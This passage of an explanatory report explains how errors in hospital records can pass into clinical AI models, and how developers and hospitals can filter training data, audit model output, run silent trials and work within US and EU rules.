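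All of these studies judged texts soon after they were written, so they provide little evidence of how far errors travel. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the signed note to later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them. Nobody appears to have done this yet for matched sets of human and AI notes. Until somebody does, the claim that errors spread further through models rests on the number of hospitals that share the same model and on experiments with individual steps.

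## Can errors be removed from records before training?

Developers can remove some errors from records before training, mainly those that break a rule or contradict another entry. The errors that models are most likely to learn often do neither, because they are common, plausible and consistent with the rest of the chart. A data team usually starts by running simple rules on every record, then has experts read only a few hundred examples.

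### Limits on impossible values

Simple programs can check that dates are valid, that codes exist and that nobody has left a required field blank. They can also check that each value is physically possible. Epic has published the limits it applied to the newer Curiosity model. Nagarathnam and colleagues dropped any measurement of zero or below, and any above these values:

| Measurement | Highest value kept |
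|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 370 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 360 mmHg |
| Weight | 1,400 lb (635 kg) |
| Height | 108 inches (274 cm) |
| Body mass index | 204 |

The weight and height limits are close to the measurements of the heaviest and tallest people on record, so they delete almost no true measurements, but they also leave in most of the wrong ones. If a nurse enters a 70 kg man's weight as 70 in a field for pounds, his recorded weight is 32 kg, which is well within the limits. A systolic pressure of 120 mistyped as 210 is also within the limits. Each limit applies to one measurement at a time, so a blood pressure reading with its two numbers swapped, such as 80 over 120, is kept too. Tighter limits would catch more of these errors, but they would also delete true readings, because a patient having an emergency can have a systolic pressure of 210.

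Range limits cannot find missing entries. If a patient has no recorded death, Epic's software fills the timeline with six-month tokens up to the end of the observation period. These tokens do not specify whether the patient was alive. This avoids counting the patient as a survivor but does not recover an unreported death.

Epic also sets minimum counts. It replaces a non-numeric laboratory result with "Other" if that result occurs fewer than 10,000 times in the whole dataset, and it blanks out combinations of dose and strength that are rarer than that. The main purpose is to keep the model's vocabulary small, but the rule also removes random errors, such as a dose mistyped in a hundred different ways, because each wrong version is rare. Models seldom learn these errors anyway. The rule keeps systematic errors, such as the same mistake made 10,000 times.

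### Removing copied and template text

Copying makes an old statement look more common than it is, so the next step is to remove duplicates. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues built a program called TRACE to make it cheaper for models to process long charts (*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, 2026). A team preparing training data could use it too.

TRACE starts from Epic's records of which templates and earlier notes went into each note. It compares the note with these sources and marks matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes the template passages and keeps only the first occurrence of each copied passage. It then looks for repetition missing from Epic's records. If a sentence or paragraph appears in the notes of more than five patients, TRACE treats it as a template and deletes it.

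TRACE, which deletes passages it identifies as copied, cut the text in the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. Physicians who reviewed samples judged that at most 6.6% of the deleted text was the clinician's own writing. Models extracted facts and predicted outcomes about as well from the shortened notes as from the originals. Cahoon and colleagues did not test how accurately TRACE identifies copied passages, because no reliable reference exists to compare it with.

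Whether TRACE removes an error depends on when the statement became false. It works best on a copied plan that was right on Monday and wrong by Wednesday, because it keeps Monday's version and deletes the later ones. The embolism entry was false from the start, so TRACE would keep the first copy. Even then, the record would contain only one wrong entry, instead of many, alongside the emergency physician's correction.

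TRACE also deletes long template passages about normal examinations, whether or not anyone did the examination, so it removes some of the errors that templates cause. It does not specifically look for examination forms with checkboxes, so some of those will remain. It also deletes true template text, which would be a problem for a model that learns to write. For example, radiologists use the same sentence for every scan without a bleed, and TRACE would delete it as a template, leaving mostly abnormal findings in the training data.

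Removing duplicates also requires deciding how similar two sentences must be to count as duplicates. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, counted a sentence as a repeat if it and an earlier sentence from the same hospital stay shared at least 80% of their combined distinct words. By that rule, 19.9% of sentences in 500 stays were repeats. The share was 16.5% for exact repeats and 23.9% under the loosest rule tested. A loose rule finds lightly edited copies, but it can also count an update as a copy. Suppose two sentences of ten different words are identical except that the first has "started" and the second has "stopped". They share 9 of 11 distinct words, or 82%, so a program that kept only the first would delete the record that treatment had stopped.

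A team can also avoid copied text by choosing which notes to train on. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) trained its model on notes from hospital divisions with less duplication. Copying was most common in clinics where patients return often, so this choice probably left out many people with long-term illnesses.

### Comparing notes with laboratory, pharmacy and claims data

Hospitals store test results, drug orders and diagnosis codes in tables, which a program can compare with the notes. For *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people check 4,101 statements from 105 MIMIC-III notes against the tables, and 1,168 (28%) did not match. The mismatch rate was 38% in discharge summaries and about 20% in notes that doctors and nurses wrote during the stay.

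A mismatch does not show which side is wrong, and Kwon and colleagues treated neither as the truth. Just over half of the mismatches concerned time, and 58% of those were differences of exactly one hour, possibly caused by the record software. So about a third of all mismatches may have nothing to do with what a clinician wrote. A team that deleted every mismatched statement would lose many true ones. The automatic checker that Kwon and colleagues built found at most 61% of the mismatches.

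Later work by the same group, *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, extended the comparison to statements that need interpretation, such as a claim that a patient's condition was improving. Annotators labelled 8,042 statements and found that 2,195 (27%) did not match the tables. The group's software checks only statements about the current stay, because the tables seldom cover earlier care. It would therefore skip a note's statement that the patient had an embolism ten years earlier.

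Checking notes against another source works best when that source is independent of the notes. The woman with ovarian cancer had notes that recorded a plan to give her heparin but no order for it, so checking the pharmacy table would have exposed the gap. Insurance claims can show whether a patient collected a prescription. Diagnosis codes are weaker evidence because hospital coders assign them from the notes, so a false diagnosis in a note can produce a matching code. A false penicillin allergy usually has no test result to contradict it.

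### Can software find the errors by reading?

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of whether a model can find a medical error by reading a note. It contains 3,848 short texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. The error can be a wrong diagnosis, next step, drug, other treatment or infectious organism. Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, and the errors in these are wrong answers written into the story. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state, and medical students added errors to half of them.

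The table shows how often physicians and models correctly judged whether a test text contains an error. About half of the texts do, so guessing would score about 50%. The two physicians judged 569 of the 925 test texts, and the models judged all of them.

| | Exam-based texts | Real hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Physician 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
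| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5, standard instructions | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, optimised instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the models in the original paper. The GPT-5 results come from *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026), which used a model to analyze the checker's mistakes on practice texts and repeatedly rewrite the checker's instructions. The same method raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, from 57.8% to 69.0%.

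Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, reached 77.0% by having two copies of a model check each text separately and a third settle disagreements. Their system identified the faulty sentence 71.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% and 66.8% for the two physicians. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and leading models have improved a great deal since, so current scores are probably higher.

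An accuracy score can hide many false alarms. Ben Abacha and colleagues' results for each type of error imply that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, found 95% of the errors but also flagged 62% of the correct texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63% and flagged 22%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 notes, assuming that 5,000 of them contain an error of this kind.

| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
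|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,100 | 20,700 | 13% |
| o1-preview | 4,800 | 58,700 | 8% |

A team that deleted every flagged note would discard far more good notes than bad ones. If a clinician reviewed the flagged notes instead, they would have to read at least seven for each error found. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, which also used MEDEC, found that adding similar worked examples to the instructions reduced false corrections of accurate sentences.

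The planted errors are also easier to find than many real ones, because each one planted in the hospital notes had to contradict at least two other parts of the text. Real errors such as a false allergy label typically don't contradict anything else in the record.

### Finding statements that the source does not support

Training examples for summaries need a different check, because their main error is including statements that aren't in the source. GPT-4 was poor at finding such statements in 2024. Hegselmann and colleagues asked it to mark the unsupported statements in 100 summaries written by doctors. With the best instructions, it found 21% of the statements that medical students had marked, and only 20% of its marks were correct.

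Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, got much better results from models trained for the job. In their method, MedVAL, one model writes a faithful text and a deliberately flawed version. A second model judges how flawed each version is, and only examples on which the two models agree go into the training set. They tested ten models on 840 texts that 12 physicians had graded. Training raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problems found, from 66% to 83% for separating safe texts from unsafe ones. The average F1 score for sorting texts into four levels of risk rose from 37% to only 51%.

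The MedVAL and GPT-4 results are not directly comparable because GPT-4 had to mark exact phrases, while Aali and colleagues asked for a verdict on a whole text. Even the two students had agreed on only about half of the phrases before discussing them. A team could use a whole-text verdict to drop bad training examples, but would still need a person or another program to repair them. Both methods also treat the source as correct, so a summary that faithfully repeats a wrong diagnosis would pass.

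### Rewriting the training examples

Dropping every summary with an unsupported statement would leave few examples, since the doctors' summaries averaged almost three such statements each. The alternative is to remove the marked statements by hand. Doing this for only 100 examples cut Llama 2's unsupported statements by 40%, but the work is slow. Hegselmann and colleagues put the reading time at 12 to 18 minutes per summary for each annotator. The table applies this rate to larger collections, assuming one reader who works 1,700 hours a year.

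| Collection | Texts | Reading time | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-cleaned examples | 100 | 20 to 30 hours | Under 0.02 |
| All the Boston summaries that the team prepared | 100,175 | 20,000 to 30,000 hours | 12 to 18 |
| NYUTron's pretraining notes | 7.25 million | 1.5 to 2.2 million hours | 850 to 1,280 |

At an assumed $100 an hour, having one reader check 100 summaries would cost $2,000 to $3,000. Using two readers and giving them time to agree, as the study did for the doctors' summaries, would raise that to about $7,200. A hospital can afford this checking for a fine-tuning set, but not for pretraining data. The estimate is low because the students checked each summary against only one section of the chart.

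Software can rewrite far more text. Hegselmann and colleagues cite *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, in which automatic revision of 45,000 training examples reduced unsupported statements. But the rewriting model can add new mistakes. Liu and colleagues had small models reword the MIMIC notes, then checked a sample of the results fact by fact. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on notes of more than 2,000 words. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share without support.

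| How the model reworded long notes | Original facts kept | Claims that the original supports | Claims per note | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note at once | 31% | 90% | 101 | About 10 |
| In passages of about 150 words | 79% | 87% | 297 | About 39 |

Cleaning notes in short passages preserved much more of each note, but the model could not see the surrounding text and filled some gaps with guesses. The most common error was misreading the clinical context. The models also confused dates, made up names to replace those the hospital had removed for privacy, and mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates. Liu and colleagues stress that these errors follow recurring patterns. Cleaning records with a model can therefore replace the clinicians' systematic errors with the model's own. The exact error rates are uncertain because the sample was small and another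 model did the checking.

### Training a model to prefer corrected summaries

A developer can also correct the model's output instead of the doctors' text. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues had their Llama model draft summaries, and an error detector flagged statements that the hospital notes did not support. The model revised its draft until the detector found no more errors or the rounds reached a limit. The team then trained the model further on pairs of first drafts and revisions, using direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of each revision relative to its draft. They needed no human labels for this training.

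This training cut the number of faulty statements found by clinicians from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. The summaries also scored higher for relevance, so the model does not seem to have improved simply by saying less. The detector was essential, because the count was 31 when the model revised its drafts without one.

The best version used MedCAT, a program that flags medical terms in the summary that are missing from the source. Hegselmann and colleagues had tested MedCAT on the doctors' summaries and found that only 7% of its flags were correct. A poor detector can apparently still provide useful training, perhaps because the model learns to be generally cautious about adding medical details. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues nevertheless warn that detector mistakes limit the method. Like MedVAL, the method does not address errors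 in the notes themselves.

### Do records show who or what wrote the text?

Labels showing where each passage came from would let a team separate typed text from copied, template and machine-written text before training. Record systems provide only some of this information. According to Cahoon and colleagues, since at least 2012 many hospital databases have logged which templates and copied notes were used to write each note. In Epic's Clarity database, which supplies notes for research, the log does not identify which words came from which source, so TRACE works this out by matching text. MIMIC-III has no such log, so researchers who use it have to guess where text came from based on repetition alone.

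Neither kind of log was designed to identify sentences drafted by an AI scribe. Without labels, a team could use the date each clinic adopted a scribe and treat earlier notes as human-written. Removing all later notes would leave almost no recent notes from a clinic that uses a scribe for most visits. The model would then learn from older practice and from clinics without scribes.

Separating sources is easier when a developer has generated its own text. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examined a large machine-generated collection that kept the original patient story in its own field, so the researchers could count each story once, however many records repeated it. They also found near-identical model output across different records. Removing the duplicates made a model better at recognising disease names overall, but did not reliably improve it on rare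 diseases.

Developers can also put labels in the training data. Nagarathnam and colleagues now mark each drug in a patient's timeline as ordered by a clinician or reported by the patient. Epic can then keep both kinds of entry, and the model can learn that they differ in reliability. Marking copied or machine-written text might work the same way, since models given two versions of a legal passage almost always chose the right one once a label identified the correction.

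### True findings that look like errors

Any rule that removes unusual entries will also remove some accurate records of unusual patients. Epic merges all births recorded before 22 weeks of pregnancy into one group, because such early dates are rare and often wrong. A few babies born at 21 weeks have survived, and in the training data their records share a token with the typing errors. Error detectors carry the same risk. They rely partly on whether a note makes medical sense, so they can mistake a true diagnosis with unusual symptoms for a planted error.

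Teams can limit the damage from cleaning by flagging doubtful entries instead of deleting them, and by counting rare diagnoses before and after each step. They can also revise a rule that removes too much. For example, the first Curiosity models included only the 10,000 most common procedures. The newer model includes every procedure with at least 10,000 recorded instances, which brought stem cell transplants back into the data.

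## How can a hospital test a model for inherited errors?

A hospital usually tests a model by comparing its output with existing records. If those records contain the same errors as the training records, a model scores higher for repeating them.

Suppose a hospital asks three models which of 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin. The records list an allergy for 100 patients, but only 10 of them are truly allergic, and nobody else is.

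| Model | Answers that match the record | Answers that are true of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every label | 1,000 | 910 |
| Is right about every patient | 910 | 1,000 |
| Calls nobody allergic | 900 | 990 |

The model that repeats every label scores best of the three when checked against the record and worst when checked against allergy tests. The model that calls nobody allergic scores well against allergy tests even though it misses all ten patients whom penicillin could harm, so an audit has to count missed allergies and false allergies separately.

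### Two cases in which the score misled

In Hegselmann and colleagues' experiment, the older model LED scored higher than GPT-4 on word overlap, but two medical students ranked GPT-4 above LED. The students also rated the doctors' own summaries, without knowing which summaries came from doctors and which from models. For consistency with the source, LED and the doctors both had a median of 3 out of 5, and a Llama 2 model trained on corrected summaries had 4. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to weaknesses in the doctors' summaries, which LED had copied most closely. The doctors' rating is probably too low, because the students checked the summaries against only one section of each chart.

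The other case concerns models that predict a patient's future diagnoses. Chronic diseases reappear at visit after visit, so a model can score well by predicting that the diagnoses already in the chart will appear again. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, measured this with an on-time rate. Among patients who developed a disease and whom the model flagged at some point, this is the share it flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. If a model flags 80 such patients, but 60 of them only after the diagnosis is in the chart, its on-time rate is 25%.

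The same New York University group trained a newer model, RAVEN, to give less weight to a diagnosis the more often it had already appeared. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest version of this nearly doubled the on-time rate for heart attacks. The model's overall score, which covers both new and repeated diagnoses, tended to fall. A hospital that chose by overall score would have picked the model that more often repeated diagnoses already in the chart.

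When the team counted only first diagnoses, the new training helped only slightly. A moderate version raised the average score for ranking patients by risk from 0.772 to 0.780 over two years, and from 0.751 to 0.752 over five. The overall score was therefore more misleading about what the models could do than about which one was better at predicting new disease.

Most repeated diagnoses are true, but a test that counts them also rewards a model for predicting false ones. If a model predicts another entry for the embolism that the 78-year-old man never had, the test marks the prediction correct whenever somebody pastes the old history again. Counting only first diagnoses removes this reward, but the test still marks a prediction correct if it matches a diagnosis that was wrong when a doctor first entered it.

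### Listing the errors and checking them elsewhere

An audit can start with a list of errors that staff know recur in the hospital's records. For each, the team notes the wrong wording, the correct entry, the clinics where it occurs and, among the records where it could occur, the share that contain it. Errors found in about half or more of those records deserve priority, because a model can repeat them in every case where they could occur. So do rarer errors that could cause serious harm.

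The list should include abbreviations with more than one meaning. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found invented content in 3.4% of them, most often a wrongly expanded acronym or drug name.

The team then needs test cases whose correct answers come from outside the notes.

| Recurring error | Independent check |
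|---|---|
| Untested penicillin allergy | Allergy test |
| Examination that nobody did | Recording of the visit, or an observer |
| Stopped drug still on the list | The patient's account and pharmacy collections |
| Missing death | Official death register |
| Old diagnosis copied forward | The earliest note, the original scan and the patient |

Existing test sets seldom meet this standard. Stanford's hospitals built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart and also runs fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for a transfer. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for each fixed task, containing the records, the instructions and the answers that clinicians agreed on. These sets can help catch a model that misreads charts, but if the clinicians worked only from the chart,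 an answer based on a false entry in it would be marked correct.

The reviewers also need a written standard. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss study, found poor agreement among physicians who graded machine-written discharge notes. Fox and colleagues reported that, in the audit of three commercial scribes, the strictness of the instructions affected the result far more than adding a second family of models and a tiebreaker, which changed it by only one percentage point. If a hospital changes its standard between two audits, it cannot compare their results.

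### Running each chart twice

For each error on the list, the team prepares two copies of a chart that are identical except that one contains the error, as in the experiment that planted unsupported diagnoses. The model then writes the same document several times from each copy.

| Error in output from the chart that contains it | Error in output from the chart without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
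| Yes | No | The model copied it from the chart |
| Yes | Yes | The model learned it in training or made it up |
| No | No | The model left it out or challenged it |
| No | Yes | Chance; run the pair again |

The rate of copying is the number of pairs in the first row divided by the total number of pairs. The second row is the relevant one for inherited errors. To find errors specific to one clinic, the team can also give the model the same facts under different clinics' headings and templates. An error that appears only under one clinic's headings suggests that the model has linked it to that style.

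The team should record whether the model stated the error as fact, kept it as a possibility, left it out or challenged it. A challenge is the most useful outcome because it prompts the clinician to check. Silent omission hides the error, and a model that omits false entries may also omit true ones, so the test needs charts with true entries of the same kind. For example, a model that leaves out 60% of false allergies and 55% of true ones is not detecting errors.

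Software can do much of the counting. Automatic checkers are poor at noticing what a note leaves out, and Fox and colleagues suspect this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look for. With a planted error, the checker can be told which item to search for. The computing is also cheap. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which planted errors in answers to medical questions to test automatic graders, cost $1,136 in fees for commercial models, including $723 for grading.

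The automatic grader needs its own checks, because its developer may update it too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, recommends keeping a log of the grader's version and instructions and periodically rechecking its grades against those of clinicians.

### How many notes to check

If an error appears in a share *p* of notes, the chance that a random sample of *n* notes contains it at least once is

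1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an error in 1% of notes, this reaches 95% at 299 notes. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *p*.

The time a clinician needs to review a model's output depends on the kind of review. At the University of California, Davis, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in a short form on an AI draft of a note from their own visit, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used a fuller method, in which clinicians read the transcript and history, compared several drafts and wrote scoring criteria. This took a median of 18 minutes per case.

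| Share of notes with the error | Notes to check | Time at 38 seconds each | Time at 18 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 18 minutes | 9 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 37 minutes | 18 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 3 hours | 90 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 32 hours | 900 hours |

The 38 seconds covers only filling in the form, by a physician who remembers the visit, so an outside reviewer would be much slower.

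These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers notice only half the cases of an error that occurs in 1% of notes, they will find it in 0.5% of notes, and the sample has to be 598 notes. The sample must also consist of notes in which the error could occur. To look for "basilar ganglia", a hospital needs about 300 reports on head scans, since 300 reports of all kinds might include only a few head scans.

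A sample large enough to find an error can still be too small to estimate how often it occurs. Three errors in 300 notes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A hospital would need about 2,300 notes from each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% after an update. Running both versions on the same charts reduces the number of notes needed, which is another reason to keep a fixed test set.

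### Clinics, patient groups and rare findings

A hospital-wide average can hide an error that is routine in one place. The clinic in the earlier example writes 7% of all notes and makes a certain error in 70% of its own. A random sample of 300 notes would include about 21 from that clinic, and about 15 of those would contain the error. The overall error rate would be about 5%, but sorting the notes by clinic would show where the errors occur. Sorting them by patients' age, sex, language or ethnicity could also show whether a model writes "claims" instead of "reports" more often for some groups.

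Ruling out a 1% error rate in each of 20 clinics would require about 6,000 notes, which would take 1,800 hours at 18 minutes each. Most hospitals could manage that only for a few clinics or a few dangerous errors.

Tracking rare findings is easier because a program can count terms in every note. Each month, the hospital can count how often machine-written and human-written notes mention conditions its doctors rarely see. It should compare the counts with laboratory results or pathology reports, which show whether the conditions themselves have become rarer. Total vocabulary is a poor substitute for these counts because it can hold steady while medical terms disappear, as in the model-collapse experiment.

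### Repeating the audit after every update

ChatEHR's operators rerun the test set for each fixed task whenever a developer updates or retires the underlying model. They also periodically extract some of the test patients' records again to check whether the hospital's data or documentation has changed.

Updates to the underlying model can matter more than a hospital's own adjustments. Shah and Hines's team at Canvas Medical tested seven versions of the company's scribe, Hyperscribe, on 823 cases. The first four, which differed in instructions and structure, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The next three scored 94% to 95%, and the jump coincided with a switch to newer underlying models. A vendor's switch to another model could also introduce a new recurring error just as suddenly.

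Testing a further version cost about $3,600 in computing. The largest expense was creating the test, which took 20 clinicians 919 hours over five months, or about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the paper's cost per set of criteria. The vendor ran the study, and its criteria measure the general quality of notes. They would detect an inherited error only if a clinician had recognised it and written a criterion for it. Some clinicians described the best drafts as ones that corrected errors already in the chart.

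### What monitoring programmes have found

Stanford's programme covers the most varied use. Between September and December 2025, Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations and used software to check every claim in the 719 summaries in the sample. The summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 were absent from it. Half of the summaries had one or none. In an earlier sample, the errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers, and who had done what. The team compared each claim with the patient's chart, so a summary that repeated a false diagnosis from the chart would pass.

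Stanford also tested MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts discharge summaries. Of 100 summaries that physicians commented on, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had invented statements (Stanford, 2026). A physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it did not mention that the patient had finished a course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers then judged that the summary posed no risk.

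The Davis physicians compared the scribe's drafts with their memory of the visit, a source outside the chart. In July and August 2024 they rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe drafted. They found omissions in 18%, invented statements in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. The hospital had asked each of the 31 physicians to rate 20 notes, but most rated fewer despite reminders. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early, so the rates may not apply to other doctors.

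Voluntary reports provide far less evidence. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians commented on only 467 of 50,123 visits recorded with one AI scribe, or 0.93%. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, found that all the comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them. Wrong drug names, doses or instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments, and sleep medicine made up 17.2%, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. Such comments can show that a type of error exists but not how common it is, and Dai and colleagues note that physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

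Reporting also declines over time. A Brussels hospital tried an assistant with 28 physicians for a month, then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report that there was less feedback than in the pilot and conclude that hospitals also need automatic monitoring.

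None of these programmes tested specifically for inherited errors. The Stanford method misses them if they are in the chart, and physicians who rate their own notes may not object to an error they make themselves.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on current patients but staff do not see its output, so it cannot affect care. NYUTron's readmission predictions were tested this way. Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, ran a length-of-stay model on 1,052 heart admissions over six months in 2024, stored its predictions, and compared them with the actual lengths of stay (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*).

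The main advantage of a silent trial in testing for inherited errors is that clinicians write their notes without the model's influence. After launch, they start signing notes that the model drafted, which is partly why the record agrees with the model. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that close agreement between a model and its users can signal overreliance. A hospital that saves the silent-trial notes can use them as a baseline for all later audits.

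A silent trial still needs a standard that is independent of the doctors' decisions. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* used one on 493 past admissions. It scored the model's choices and the doctors' choices against prescribing rules that the researchers had fixed beforehand, and the model followed the rules more closely. If the researchers had treated the doctors' prescriptions as the right answers, the doctors would have scored 100%, and any better choice by the model would have counted as a mistake. The study did not examine whether patients would have done better on the model's choices.

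Silent trials vary in practice, and there is no formal guidance on how to run them, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. An international project called CANAIRI is preparing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools (University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

### Signed notes and patients' corrections

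After launch, the most important errors are those that remain after the clinician's review. A hospital can sample signed notes and compare each with the model's draft and with an independent source. In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers judged the model's advice harmful in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations were in the final notes. Clinicians left the documentation unchanged in 62% of visits.

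Data on how much doctors edit drafts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Davis physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. A fall in editing could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely, and a hospital can tell which only by checking a sample of notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply note-by-note figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, so a hospital should test this data feed before relying on it.

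The survey by Bell and colleagues suggests that patients can notice errors that nobody could find from the chart alone. A hospital can log every correction request with the disputed entry, the clinic and whether software drafted the note. If several patients of one clinic dispute the same diagnosis, that is a stronger lead than the same number of unrelated complaints. Once staff confirm a correction, they can add the case to the test set, since its answer came from outside the notes.

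A hospital cannot calculate an error rate from patients' correction requests, because many patients never read their notes and some request corrections far more often than others. Patients are also unlikely to question a wrong anatomical term or a record of a normal examination that they do not remember.

### What a hospital cannot test without the training data

These tests check a model's output, so a hospital can run them on a product whose vendor discloses nothing. They can show that a model writes "basilar ganglia" when the chart does not contain it, but finding out whether the model inherited the phrase or made it up requires a search of the training records.

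The hospital also cannot search for errors it has not thought of. Its list comes from its own records, but a model trained elsewhere may have learned another hospital's mistakes. Finding none of the listed errors in 300 notes is no evidence about unlisted ones. The best available check for those is to read a random sample of the model's output without a list, but reviewers may accept an unfamiliar error that looks plausible.

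A hospital cannot tell whether the model has already seen the test cases, so public notes such as those in MIMIC are risky. Notes written after the developer finished training the model are safer, although some will contain machine-written text.

A hospital cannot rely on ordinary benchmarks to find inherited errors, because models trained on deliberately falsified text did as well on them as clean models. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) want developers who train on patient notes to document which record systems the notes came from, which years they cover and how the developer filtered them. They compare this to drug makers disclosing where their ingredients come from. Their concern is sabotage, but the same documents would help a hospital trace accidental errors.

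Some health systems avoid part of the problem by running the software themselves. Alberta's health service developed Berta, an open-source scribe that a hospital can run on its own computers. The hospital can choose and audit Berta's speech recognition and language model (*Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*). It can also decide when to update and keep an old version for comparison. It still won't know what the language model was trained on unless the model's developer has published that.

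A vendor that will not release its training data could still search it on a hospital's behalf. The hospital would send its list of wrong phrases, and the vendor would report how often each phrase and its correct form appear in the data. For "basilar ganglia", these counts would let outsiders check Google's explanation.

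## What do laws and accreditors require, and who must correct an error?

Only a vendor can search its own training data. In the United States, a federal rule has required some vendors to describe that data to hospitals, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to limit errors in training data, but that duty does not apply to medical devices until 2028.

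| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Errors in training records | Errors in the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification of record software | AI disclosure duty ends on 28 December | Vendor describes the data, not its errors | Vendor reports test results |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support | In force since January | Not for exempt software | Only if the software counts as a device |
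| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary | No | Hospitals monitor their own tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts in August 2028 for medical devices | Yes | Only indirectly |
| UK medicines regulator's guidance on AI scribes | In force since July | No | Only if the scribe counts as a device |
| NHS England's scribe guidance and supplier registry | Current version dates from July | No | Suppliers and hospitals assess safety |

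### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, vendors whose certified software includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, lists some of them, such as who funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

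The 31 facts do not include the number of wrong entries in the training data. A vendor could fully describe its training patients without mentioning, or even knowing, that most of their penicillin allergy labels were false. The description could still help a hospital decide which errors to test for.

ONC first planned to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and to "fully remove" the AI model cards, the documents that hold these facts, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, known as HTI-5, drops only 14 criteria and revises seven, but it still removes the model cards. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress.

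ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance discouraged investment. It also considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers are the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. For recurring errors, the commenters have the better argument, because a committee can use a description of the training data to choose what to test, even if a doctor looking at one alert can do little with it.

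The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools. It could therefore cover an error that mainly affects one ethnic group, but it doesn't cover one that affects everybody equally.

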